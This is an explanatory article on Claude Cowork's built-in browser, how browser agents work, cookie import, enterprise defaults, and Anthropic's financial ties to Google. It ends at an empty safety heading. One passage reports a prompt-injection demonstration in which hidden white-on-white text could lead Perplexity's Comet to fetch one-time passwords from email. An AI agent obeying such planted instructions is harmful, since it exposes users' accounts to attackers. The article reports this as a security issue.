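# Claude Cowork's built-in browser and AI developers' moves away from Google Chrome

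## How does an AI agent use a web browser?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and navigating. The user describes a task in ordinary words, such as comparing flights or filling in a form, and the agent uses whatever websites the task requires. Companies that make browser agents include Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), Perplexity (which began with an AI search engine) and Google, whose agent is built on its Gemini models. Google also makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, so an Anthropic or OpenAI agent that works in Chrome is working inside a competitor's product. In August 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, its own browser.

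### The browser, its extensions and its cookies

A web browser fetches pages from a website's server, draws them on the screen and sends back what the user types and clicks. A page arrives as code, much of it in the markup language HTML, and the browser turns that code into an internal tree of headings, buttons and text boxes. Browsers also keep a simplified version of this tree, called the accessibility tree, for the screen readers that blind people use, and agents rely heavily on it too.

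Chromium is open-source browser code that anyone may copy, change and ship. Chrome is the product Google makes from it, which the Chromium developers describe as the open-source project "built, packaged, and distributed by Google". Google's additions on Linux include extra video and audio formats and the keys that connect the browser to Google's online services. Microsoft Edge, Opera, Brave and Perplexity's Comet also use Chromium's code. A company can therefore give up Chrome and still depend on Chromium, which is mostly Google's work. Sreekanta (2025), in *Announcing Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers*, put Google's share of the contributions made in 2024 at about 94 percent, and the cost of maintenance alone at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

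Google's *What are extensions?* defines browser extensions as small programs that customize browsing, and ad blockers are a familiar example. An extension for an AI agent needs far more access than that definition suggests, because the agent must be able to do most of what the user can do. OpenAI has one for its agent Codex. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Chrome may ask the user to accept permissions that include reading and changing all data on all websites, reading and changing the browsing history on every signed-in device, and managing downloads. OpenAI adds its own limits, such as a default rule that Codex must ask before it uses a new website.

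Then there are logins. The web's basic protocol keeps no memory from one request to the next, so a site needs some way to recognise a user who has already signed in. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies*, a reference page for web developers, sets out the usual method:

1. The user sends a name and password to the server.
2. If they are correct, the server replies with a cookie, a small piece of data, which contains a session ID.
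3. The browser stores the cookie and sends it back with later requests to that site.
4. The server checks the ID and, if it is still valid, returns the user's own version of the page.

After the second step the password plays no part. Whoever holds the cookie can usually act as the user, and MDN gives the example of a criminal who steals a session ID and takes over the victim's bank account. The same property has an honest use: a user can copy the cookie into another browser and arrive there already signed in. (Strictly, web developers reserve the name "session cookie" for a cookie with no expiry date. The looser and more common sense, any cookie that keeps a user signed in, is the one that matters for agents.)

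### The agent's loop

A language model can't click anything. It takes in text and images and produces text, so another piece of software has to stand between the model and the browser. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes the division of labour: the model requests an action, the software performs it, and the model never connects to the machine directly. For a web page the loop runs like this:

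1. The software captures the current page, as text, as a screenshot or as both, and sends it to the model along with the user's request.
2. The model replies with an action, for instance a left click at a point 512 pixels across the screen and 742 down.
3. The software carries out the action in the browser, which may load a new page, open a dialog or submit a form.
4. The software captures the result and returns it to the model, which chooses the next action.

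*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as ending when the agent has finished the task, can make no more progress or decides to stop. Anthropic's sample code also caps the number of rounds so that a stuck agent doesn't run up a bill. Claude can request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot, and the software runs them in order and stops at the first failure.

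The form in which the model receives the page matters a lot. Raw HTML is very long. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a form box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML. In the accessibility tree, the box and its heading take two entries, and the box has the reference number 39. To fill it in, the model only has to specify element 39 and the text to enter. Vardanyan, who runs a browser-agent company, also found that the tree works less well on the many sites with unlabelled buttons, and that it may not show when one window is covering another.

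A screenshot does show such things. It also lets an agent work in applications that nobody designed for automation, as Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* stresses. But the model then has to click the right spot. In October 2025 Vardanyan tried OpenAI's browser Atlas on calendars whose days were 24 pixels wide, and Atlas sometimes needed several minutes of repeated attempts to pick a date. Models have improved a good deal since, and developers can also give them both screenshots and the page's structure, as the tool described in Anthropic's *Browser use tool* does for Claude.

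Neither form removes the delay between looking and acting. The page can keep changing while the model works out its next step, which can take seconds. Jiang and colleagues give an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area the agent was about to click. The agent then clicks the advertisement, which a person would probably have noticed.

The loop also exposes agents to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in web content to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. This is possible because the same model receives both the page's content and the user's request. Vardanyan describes a demonstration by security researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, who hid instructions in places such as white text on a white background. If a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it could follow those instructions and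 fetch one-time passwords from the user's email.

### Five places to put the browser

The model normally runs on the AI company's servers, but products differ in who supplies the browser, which computer it runs on and whose logins it contains. For instance, 9to5Google (2026) reported that when Google's agent works in Chrome, the model runs in the cloud while the clicks happen on the user's device.

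| Arrangement | Whose browser software | Where the browser runs | Which logins it uses | What must stay on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension in the user's browser (Anthropic's Claude in Chrome) | Google's, with the AI company's extension added | User's computer | The user's existing logins in Chrome | Chrome |
| Built-in browser (Claude Cowork, ChatGPT desktop app) | The AI company's, inside its desktop app | User's computer | Logins made in that browser or, with Claude, copied into it | The desktop app |
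| Cloud browser (ChatGPT Work) | The AI company's | A remote computer | Logins that the user makes there | Nothing |
| Standalone AI browser (Perplexity's Comet) | The AI company's | User's computer | The user's logins in that browser | That browser |
| Browser maker's own agent (Gemini in Chrome) | Google's, agent included | User's computer | The user's existing logins in Chrome | Chrome |

Suppose a bookkeeper needs this month's invoices from a supplier's website, and the agent has no connector (a direct link for requesting files from the supplier's system). Somebody has to open the site, sign in, find the billing page and go through the invoices one by one.

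With an extension, the bookkeeper stays in Chrome. The bookkeeper installs Claude in Chrome from Google's Chrome Web Store and signs in to Claude. If the bookkeeper has already signed in to the supplier's site, no one has to log in again, because Claude works in the same browser and uses the same login cookie. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes almost the same task, in which Claude opens the tabs, reads each invoice and builds a spreadsheet of amounts and dates. Chrome has to stay open, and the bookkeeper also needs Anthropic's desktop app if Claude is to work with files on the computer, such as last month's budget.

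A built-in browser requires the desktop app but no extension. The bookkeeper describes the task, and a browser opens in a panel beside the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* gives collecting a month's invoices from a vendor portal as an example of a job to hand over while the user does something else. The browser starts with no logins, so the bookkeeper either signs in to the supplier's site in the panel or imports the cookie from another browser. By late November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, Mac users could import from Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium or Firefox, but Windows users could import only from Firefox. A bookkeeper with Chrome on Windows would have to sign in by hand. After that, the login stays available to Claude in later sessions on the same computer.

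The app must also stay open and online. The bookkeeper can direct the work from a phone while away, but the browser becomes unavailable if someone turns the computer off or closes the app (Voorhees, 2026, *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork*). OpenAI's desktop app has a similar browser. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* told users to install a Browser plugin in the app before opening the browser. This browser also keeps its cookies separate from Chrome's. For tasks that need a session the user already has in Chrome, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the Codex extension instead.

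A cloud browser needs no installation. The bookkeeper, who needs a paid plan that includes the feature, starts the task from the ChatGPT website or a phone and approves access to the supplier's site. The agent pauses at the sign-in page, and the bookkeeper types the username and password into a secure form, along with a security code if the site requires one. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that these details go straight to the remote browser and that the model does not see them. The bookkeeper can then turn off the computer, and the agent continues working until it needs an answer or a confirmation.

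The supplier's website may block a browser that runs on a remote machine. OpenAI warns that this can happen with its cloud browser even when the site works normally in the user's own browser, and the fallback is to open the page there. The bookkeeper then has to fetch the invoices by hand or use an agent that runs on their own computer.

A standalone AI browser requires the biggest change of habit. Instead of adding an agent to Chrome, the bookkeeper installs a new browser such as Comet, which Vardanyan dates to July 2025, and signs in to the supplier's site there. Atlas, which OpenAI launched that October and has since closed, had a ChatGPT sidebar with an optional agent mode that worked across the user's tabs. A whole browser is a lot to install for a single batch of invoices. It makes more sense for someone who moves all their browsing to it, and the agent then works alongside their email,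 bank and everything else, much as an extension does in Chrome.

For someone who already uses Chrome, Google's own agent, auto browse, takes the least setup because it is part of Gemini in Chrome. The bookkeeper clicks a button at the top of the browser, describes the task, checks the plan that Gemini proposes and starts it. Gemini works in its own tab, so the bookkeeper can visit other sites while it runs. If the supplier's site requires a login, Gemini can, with the bookkeeper's permission, use Google Password Manager without receiving the password. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists fetching receipts as a suitable task. In July 2026 Google set a daily limit of 20 tasks for AI Pro subscribers and 200 for subscribers to the more expensive Ultra plan.

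Gemini and Claude in Chrome can thus collect the same invoices in the same browser with the same login. But Google supplies the browser, the agent and the password manager, while Anthropic supplies an extension that users have to get from Google's store.

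## What did Anthropic change in August 2026?

On 26 August 2026 Anthropic added a browser to the Claude desktop app for Claude Cowork to use. That day it also took Claude in Chrome, its extension for Google's browser, out of beta. Users who already used the extension stayed in Chrome unless they changed a setting, and users without it got the new browser.

### From a Chrome pilot to a second browser

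Anthropic had launched the extension exactly a year earlier, on 26 August 2025, for 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its more expensive plans, and put other volunteers on a waiting list. It kept the group small because of prompt injection. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) explains that internal testers couldn't reproduce all the ways people browse or all the attacks they might meet, so the company wanted to learn from a few trusted users first.

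Access then grew in steps, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. The extension went to 10,000 Max subscribers on 16 September, to the rest of the waiting list on 29 September and to every Max subscriber on 24 November. On 18 December it reached all paying subscribers, including those on the cheaper Pro plan and the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations. It was still in beta, but by then Claude could work across several tabs and repeat a task on a schedule. The December update also let users start a task in the desktop app and have Claude do the web part in Chrome, which is how Cowork would later use websites.

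Cowork arrived on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Max subscribers with a Mac. Anthropic applied the methods of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to office work such as reports and spreadsheets. Anthropic's *Release notes* date Cowork's general release on Mac and Windows to 9 April, and the start of its rollout to the web and phones to 7 July. From July, a Cowork session could run on Anthropic's servers and continue after the user closed the laptop, but the user's browser was still on the laptop. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* describes the desktop version as the full one because Claude can also use local files and the browser only there.

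Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, got a built-in browser about seven weeks before Cowork, its tool for office workers. According to Anthropic (2026), the desktop version of Claude Code gained a browser in the week of 6 July that lets Claude read and click through outside websites. Claude used the same tools on these sites that it already had for testing a programmer's own unfinished site. The Decoder's *Claude Code now has a built-in browser* reported that the browser had a clean profile with no saved logins.

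(A week before the Claude Code browser, Anthropic had announced that Claude in Chrome was "generally available", the same words it used in August. The earlier notice, from Anthropic (2026), concerned only the link between Claude Code and the extension.)

On 12 August, two weeks before Cowork got its own browser, Anthropic tied it more closely to Chrome by turning the Claude in Chrome extension's side panel into a Cowork session. Conversations in the panel had been separate from those in Claude's own apps. Now they went into the user's history, the user's connectors worked in the panel, and a task that began in a Chrome tab could continue on a phone. Max and Team subscribers got the change first, with Pro to follow over the next few weeks.

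### The two releases of 26 August

The general release of the extension mostly changed how much Claude could do without asking, since every paid plan had already had the beta for eight months. Two weeks before the release, automatic approval was optional. It became the default with the release, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. A classifier, which is a separate AI filter, compares each action with the user's request and blocks it if the two don't match. Users can go back to approving actions by hand.

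The extension still ran only in Chrome, not in Edge, Brave or other Chromium-based browsers, and it didn't work on phones. Someone who used Safari or Firefox had to install Chrome before Cowork could use the extension. The built-in browser removed that requirement because it works whatever browser the user normally has. Anthropic argued that many web tasks "don't need your browser, just a browser".

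Since March, some subscribers had already been able to avoid Chrome by letting Claude control the whole screen, including any open browser, as part of a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, Claude first tries a connector, because a direct link is faster and more precise, then a browser, and takes over the screen only if neither works. The built-in browser therefore matters most for sites without a connector, such as a supplier's portal or an old internal system.

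Anthropic suggested the built-in browser for jobs that the user can hand over and leave for a while, such as gathering research for a report. It still recommended the extension for work on pages that the user already has open and is signed in to, such as updating customer records, working through an inbox or editing a document. These are some of the most common things people do in a browser at work, which counts against press reports that Anthropic was cutting Google out.

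### How the built-in browser works

The side panel shows Claude loading pages, clicking and typing, and links in Claude's record of the task also open there. Users can visit a page themselves by typing in its address. Anthropic says the built-in browser can do the same things on a page as the extension.

The session and the browser often run in different places. Under the arrangement that Anthropic introduced in July, the session runs on its servers. The browser runs on the user's computer, inside the desktop app, so each click that Claude decides on has to reach the app, and the app then loads the page over the user's own internet connection. To the website it looks like traffic from the user's device, as Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* points out, even if the user is directing the work from a phone. (On Enterprise plans, cloud sessions are off until an administrator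 enables them, so there the session usually runs on the same computer as the browser.)

This is why the desktop app has to stay open and online even though the session doesn't depend on it. Suppose Cowork prepares a report every Monday at seven. If the laptop is shut, the task still starts on time, and Claude can fetch figures through connectors. But if a figure is on a dashboard without a connector, Claude has no browser to open the dashboard in until somebody wakes the laptop.

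Importing cookies is quicker than signing in to each site by hand, and the browser offers to do it the first time it opens. The user picks a browser to copy from, then chooses which sites to include from a list. At the August launch, Anthropic left banking, email and single sign-on sites unchecked by default, so users who accepted the list unchanged did not copy their most sensitive logins. A single sign-on account opens many others, such as an employer's payroll and travel systems, so its cookie can give access to far more than a cookie for one shop.

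By late November Anthropic had reversed this. In the later version of its help page, Anthropic tells users that every site in the list starts selected and that they should clear any they don't want. Banking, email and sign-in sites are labelled and appear at the top, so they are harder to overlook than before, but a user who clicks straight through now copies the cookies for every site. This is an odd default, because on the same page Anthropic strongly advises against using either browser for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data. Anthropic also blocks Claude from sites it classes as high-risk, which may limit the harm, but it doesn't explain on the page why banking cookies are selected by default.

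After the launch, Anthropic also added Brave and Chromium to the browsers Mac users could import from, and gave Linux users, who had started with only Firefox, the same list. No one could import from Safari, and Windows users could still import only from Firefox, probably because Chrome protects its cookies more tightly on Windows.

### Which browser Claude chooses

The default depends on what the user had before:

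- If the user already uses Claude in Chrome, it stays the default for web tasks in Cowork.
- If the user doesn't have the extension, or is new to browser use in Cowork, Claude uses the built-in browser.
- Either kind of user can change the default with a setting called "Preferred browser", or ask for the other browser in a particular task.

So nobody who relied on the extension lost it or had to opt back in. But over time the rule favours the built-in browser, because new customers start with it and have to get the extension from the Chrome Web Store if they want it. Anthropic hasn't said how many people use each.

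When the preferred browser isn't available, for instance because the desktop app is closed, Claude tells the user. It then continues with the other browser if the user asked for something from the web without naming a browser, but asks before switching if the user named one.

This fallback can surprise people who send tasks from a phone. The built-in browser can do those tasks only if the desktop app is open. The Chrome extension doesn't need the app to be open, although the session must still be connected to a desktop computer. Suppose a user prefers the built-in browser because it keeps Claude away from their Chrome accounts, but still has the extension installed. If they close the Claude app and then send a web task from their phone, Anthropic's rules allow Claude to say that the built-in browser is offline and continue in Chrome, where they are signed in. Asking for the built-in browser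 by name avoids this, because Claude then has to check before switching to Chrome.

### The settings for organisations

On the Team plan, which is for groups of up to 150 people, both browsers were on by default from the start. Anthropic wrote in its 12 August post that the extension was off by default on Enterprise plans, and that administrators could turn it on and limit it to approved sites. In its late August guidance, Anthropic applied the same default to the built-in browser and advised administrators to read about the risks first and start with a short list of permitted sites.

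By 5 October the default had changed. According to Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*, updated that day, both browsers are on for Enterprise customers unless they have already turned them off. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* stated the same rule around the beginning of November. Administrators who were content with the August default had no reason to turn anything off, so on a plain reading of the new rule, both browsers came on in their organisations.

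The change affects the built-in browser more than the extension. Even with the setting on, someone has to install the extension in each employee's Chrome, and most large companies already control which extensions their staff may add. The built-in browser comes with the desktop app, so once the setting is on, any employee with the app and access to Cowork also has the browser. Company rules about Chrome extensions don't block it, so an IT department that wants to keep Claude off the web has to use Anthropic's own controls as well.

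One of those controls does apply to both the extension and the built-in browser. Administrators can list the sites that Claude may visit, or the sites that it must never visit. The lists restrict only Claude. If an employee types the address of a forbidden site into the built-in browser, the page still loads, under a banner about the organisation's policy, but Claude's tools stop working on that page.

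The October defaults don't apply to organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data. For these customers, both browsers stay off until one of the organisation's owners turns them on. Even then, Anthropic says, the extension can't open any site until an owner allows particular sites or changes the general policy. A stricter HIPAA configuration is available for Claude Code and Cowork sessions that run on employees' own computers. Organisations that have applied it can't turn on the built-in browser at all.

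By late November, Anthropic had also given administrators a separate switch for cookie import, which is on by default except in organisations that have enabled HIPAA. Turning it off prevents new imports, but cookies already imported remain until they expire or employees clear them. A company that objects to the new preselected list therefore also has to ask its staff to clear those cookies. In October, the main switch for the built-in browser had no effect on the browser in Claude Code. By late November, turning it off also restricted the latest version of that browser to test sites on the programmer's own machine.

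### Cowork merges with chat

Three weeks after the browser launch, on 16 September, Anthropic began to merge Cowork with its ordinary chatbot. Until then, users had to decide at the outset whether a request was a question for chat or a task for Cowork. *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced a single product that makes this decision itself, available first to Pro and Max subscribers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* that Team and Free plans would follow and that Claude Code would remain separate for now. In the merged product, Claude asks before acting by default, but users can let it continue and check in only when something needs a closer look.

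The merger made everything Cowork does available from any conversation, so a web task no longer has to begin in Cowork. A user can start with a simple question about a supplier and end up with Claude working through the supplier's website. Nolan describes the merger as part of a wider effort by AI companies to build one app for searching, writing, coding and routine work, which would give them a more direct relationship with users and keep users in the app for longer. The browser in the side panel serves the same purpose, because users don't have to leave Claude while it works on a website.

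Organisations got the merged version later. In early October, Team and Enterprise customers still had chat and Cowork as separate options. By late November, the merged version was also reaching subscribers to Ultra, a $200-a-month plan, and organisations could have it if they had turned on a setting called "Chat and Cowork unified". Anthropic still uses the Cowork name on its website, but now describes the product as part of Claude.

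Anthropic said little about the browser after August. Its general release notes, which run to 12 November, omit the launch and have no entry on the browser for the autumn. Anthropic described the new import defaults and the extra administrator controls in help pages instead. Neither the merger nor these changes altered the basic choice between the two browsers. In late November, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* repeated the August rule that existing users of the extension keep it as their default. In early December, the company was still advertising the built-in browser on Cowork's page.

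## Is Anthropic cutting Google out?

Anthropic is cutting Google out in one respect, since a new user of Cowork can give Claude a task on a website without having Chrome installed. But Google still supplies some of the chips that Claude runs on, sells Claude to its own cloud customers and owns nearly 14 percent of Anthropic. The idea that Anthropic is cutting Google out comes from Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation*, published in the week of the August launch.

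### The argument about one window

Gizmodo argues that chatbots had already weakened Google's hold on search, because people can ask ChatGPT for a summary and skip the list of links. Google's hold on browsing still looked safe, with Chrome accounting for close to 70 percent of the world's web traffic in July, according to the analytics company Statcounter. But Gizmodo says Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity all want to turn their chatbots into agents through which people run their whole digital lives from a single window. If an agent can open websites by itself, its user has one less reason to open Chrome.

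There is some support for this in Anthropic's launch post, where the company told users that they could hand over the web part of a task and "stay where you are". The merger of Cowork with ordinary chat in September also supports it. Gizmodo was more careful in its article than in its headline, and correctly wrote that the new browser removed the need for a Chrome extension "for many routine tasks".

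Other outlets mostly covered the launch without presenting it as a contest with Google. The coverage closest to Gizmodo's was *Claude now has its own browser* (2026), which TNW (The Next Web) published the next day. TNW also cited Chrome's share of traffic and thought it made the launch worth noticing. But its main concern was that people were getting a browser they had never been asked to choose, and that European rules on browser choice didn't cover it. Google appears in that argument mainly as the company those rules were meant to restrain.

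Voorhees, writing for the Apple news site MacStories, compared Anthropic's browser with OpenAI's and didn't discuss a rivalry with Google. He was interested in how both companies had isolated the agent's browsing by moving it away from the user's everyday browser, which he called a good starting point for security. He hadn't yet received the feature and worked from Anthropic's documentation, which may be why he got the details of logins right.

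eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* (2026) concentrated on office work, especially on sites without connectors. In eWeek's view, the most important change was that users could now decide, site by site, which of their accounts Claude could use. It came close to contradicting Gizmodo on strategy, too. OpenAI had just closed Atlas, and eWeek argued that Anthropic had made an easier bet than trying to win browser market share, by putting the browser inside an app that people already use.

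Both readings can be true, because Anthropic can move some tasks out of Chrome without competing for people's everyday browsing.

### Four statements in the article

Gizmodo made several factual claims about the browser, and four of them don't hold up well against Anthropic's documents.

The first concerns logins. Gizmodo wrote that the browser had no access to a user's logins for email, banking and other services unless the user entered them manually. But the launch post, which Gizmodo quoted, said users could bring logins over from another browser, and that same day Anthropic's help page gave instructions for importing the cookies. Gizmodo was nearly right about email and banking sites, which Anthropic left unselected in August, but a user could still import those logins by ticking a box.

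Gizmodo concluded from this that Anthropic had designed the browser for "quick searches for publicly available information". TNW likewise called the browser a tool for fetching public information rather than acting as the user. But the first examples in Anthropic's post were filling in a form, pulling numbers from a dashboard and working through a portal that has no connector. Filling in a form isn't a search, and dashboards and portals usually require a login.

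Correcting this mistake strengthens Gizmodo's larger argument. A browser that stays signed in to a company's suppliers and internal systems can take over work that employees would otherwise do in Chrome for much of the day, while one for quick public lookups would take very little from Chrome.

The third claim, which TNW repeated, was that users could "revert" to Claude in Chrome in the settings. The word wrongly suggests that Anthropic had moved people off the extension. Existing users kept it as their default, and those who had never installed it had nothing to revert to. Both outlets also reported that the browser was on by default, and TNW explicitly included Enterprise customers. But in August, Enterprise administrators had to turn it on first, as eWeek reported.

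Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic "took direct aim at Google" in the post, and quoted two sentences as evidence. In the first, Anthropic explained that Cowork had until then needed access to the user's browser through the extension. In the second, it wrote that many web tasks "don't need your browser, just a browser". Gizmodo left out the sentence between them, in which Anthropic wrote that the extension is "still the right choice" for work on a page the user already has open. With that sentence included, the passage is advice on when to use each of two Anthropic products.

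Anthropic doesn't mention Google in the post, though it mentions Chrome in the extension's name and in the list of browsers from which users can import logins. It contrasts Claude's browser with the user's own, which holds the user's tabs, bookmarks and passwords: "It's Claude's browser, not yours." The extension works only in Chrome, so "your browser" meant Google's in practice, and the launch affects Google whatever Anthropic intended. But the post is poor evidence of an attack, and it's hard to see how Anthropic could have taken direct aim at Google in public and done so "quietly".

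Anthropic's changes to the extension that month are better evidence of its intentions. It brought Cowork into the extension's side panel and took the extension out of beta. It would have had little reason to do either if it were preparing to abandon Chrome.

### Chrome, its store and the code underneath

The headline can also mean several things, because Google makes or supplies much more than Chrome. Anthropic could drop Google from one part of Cowork and keep it in another.

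Safari and Firefox users no longer have to install Chrome just for Cowork. Google therefore loses the new Chrome installations that the extension had been bringing it from this group.

Someone who already uses Chrome probably keeps it open for everything they do themselves. On a Mac, they may even sign in to a site in Chrome and copy the cookie into Claude's browser. Google then loses the page visits that Claude makes but keeps the user. Without usage figures from Anthropic, nobody outside the company can tell how many visits that is. Gizmodo's 70 percent figure measures Chrome's overall position, which one feature in one desktop app is unlikely to have changed much.

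New users also don't need the Chrome Web Store, and Anthropic can ship a new version of its browser without going through Google.

It is less certain whether the browser still uses Google's code. GadgetBond's *Claude Cowork just got its own browser* (2026) called it a "dedicated Chromium browser", but Anthropic doesn't name the underlying software in its launch post or the browser's help page, so the Chromium claim still rests on second-hand reports.

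Cowork's built-in browser probably runs on Chromium. Chromium is the usual choice for a company that needs a browser inside an app for macOS, Windows and Linux, and Anthropic offers this one on all three. Anthropic also promises that the browser can do everything on a page that its extension can do in Chrome, which would be easier if both ran on the same code. This evidence isn't conclusive, because other software could also meet both requirements.

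If the browser does use Chromium, Anthropic still relies on Google's work, but Google has less control over it than over a Chrome extension. Google can remove an extension from its store, but it can't withdraw Chromium code that another company has already built into its product, because that code is open source. Anthropic would still need new security fixes, most of which it would get from Google's engineers or have to write itself.

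### Web search

Gizmodo treated search and browsing as two parts of Google's business and at one point confused them, writing that Claude opens the browser when a prompt requires a web search. Anthropic says the browser opens when a task needs a website. For example, if a user asks Claude to collect invoices from a named supplier, Claude can go to the supplier's site without searching.

Anthropic doesn't name a search provider for the built-in browser in its launch post or on its help page. A browser's maker usually decides which search engine handles searches typed into the address bar, and in Chrome that is normally Google. Anthropic could choose a different one. Google would still receive the query if Anthropic chose Google or if Claude searched on Google's website.

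Google might earn less when an agent does the searching, because it makes much of its money by showing advertisements to people, and an agent that reads a results page is presumably a poor audience. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising product in Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. The company's revenue came from subscriptions and from charges for using its models. So Anthropic could reduce the number of people who see Google's advertisements without competing with Google for advertisers.

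That would be a serious loss for Google if it happened on a large scale. But the cause would mostly be people asking chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine, a shift that began years before Cowork had a browser.

### Chips and cloud computing

The model that directs Claude's browser may run on servers that contain Google's chips. In a post about its partnership with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, Anthropic said it trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs (chips that Google designed for AI), Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's graphics processors. Amazon remains its main cloud provider. Anthropic argued that using several kinds of chip lets it match each job to the best hardware and makes the service more resilient.

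Anthropic already had a large business relationship with Google before the browser launch. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to one million of Google's TPU chips. The expansion was worth tens of billions of dollars and would bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said Anthropic chose the chips for their performance relative to their price.

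Much more detail became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed the registration statement for its IPO. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, worked through the first version, and Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, covered the amended version of 2 November. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, then described what changed when the company sold its shares later that month. Together they give the following picture of the money between Google and Anthropic:

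| Agreement | Who pays | Amount | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less |
| More TPU capacity, for delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Anthropic | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Google is one of several suppliers; the sum depends on delivery, deployment and prices |
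| Shares bought under a March 2026 agreement | Google | About $10 billion | No votes |
| Shares bought alongside the IPO in November 2026 | Google | About $10 billion | $83 a share; no votes |
| Further financing, available until December 2030 | Google, if Anthropic asks | Up to $10 billion | Anthropic must meet conditions on revenue and computing agreements |

Anthropic can't easily get out of the minimum for cloud services. According to Zinner, it can end the agreement only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Using less computing power than expected doesn't allow Anthropic to end it. The minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year, by Sean's arithmetic, nearly as much as Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Google's minimum is also larger than Amazon's ($110.0 billion) or Microsoft's ($44.9 billion).

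The commitment grew after Anthropic launched the browser. The minimum was about $114.5 billion in the October filing and almost $7 billion higher in the amended version a week later. An earlier report had put the Google Cloud commitment at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner couldn't establish whether that figure covered the same agreements, so the filing may not be a correction. Some of the money in the TPU estimate will go to other suppliers, so adding the full estimate to Google's total would overstate it.

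Google depends on this business much less than Anthropic does. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculated that the yearly minimum equals about 4 percent of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's filings refer only to "a private company" without naming Anthropic. Anthropic spent about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and the Google minimum is more than an eighth of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to such spending.

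Google also helps Anthropic find customers, so Anthropic would lose a sales channel as well as a supplier if it cut Google out. Companies can buy access to Claude through Google's, Amazon's, and Microsoft's clouds. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. That comes to about $7.8 billion, though Google's marketplace accounts for only part of it.

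Anthropic has usually added chip and cloud suppliers while keeping the ones it has. The browser fits that pattern. Anthropic added a way for Claude to use the web without Chrome, then kept developing the Chrome-based one.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google was an important shareholder in Anthropic well before 2026. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google had invested more than $3 billion and owned 14 percent of the company, according to court filings from 2025. Google had no voting rights, board seat or right to send a board observer. The US Justice Department had earlier proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the proposal.

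In the March 2026 agreement, Google bought its $10 billion of non-voting shares and promised up to $20 billion more. It also received an option to buy shares alongside the IPO. Using the option, which Google did, would reduce the remaining financing by up to half. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) listed Google among seven companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, that had together bought $26.0 billion of its Class N shares in a private sale. Google's part was about $10 billion, which left another $10 billion of the promised financing available.

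Class N shares give their owners a claim on the company's value but generally no votes. Anthropic projected that Google would hold 13.7 percent of its stock after the sale and Amazon 14.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic expected an entity called Founder LLC to have 50.1 percent of the votes. The agreements cap Google's ownership at 14.99 percent, although Zinner points out that Google can waive its own cap.

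Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the two companies' stakes were together worth more than $300 billion at the offer price. Lichtenberg also reported that both companies rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models while selling their own AI that competes with Claude.

The published agreements don't fully show whether Google could use its money to influence what Anthropic does with browsers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including chip prices and the revenue targets that Google's funding depends on. Still, the remaining $10 billion can't give Google much leverage, because Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected at the time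 to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Anthropic's need for computing capacity seems to be a much stronger source of influence, since cash can't replace chips that haven't yet been built and installed.

None of these deals is about browsing, and a company can rent Google's chips while competing with Google for users. In the body of its article, Gizmodo claimed only that Anthropic was trying to push Google out of web browsing, which is more plausible than the headline. But if Cowork takes work away from Chrome and Anthropic becomes more valuable as a result, nearly 14 percent of the gain belongs to Google, though its shares don't give it a vote on whether Claude stays in Chrome.

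## Is a separate browser safer than an extension?

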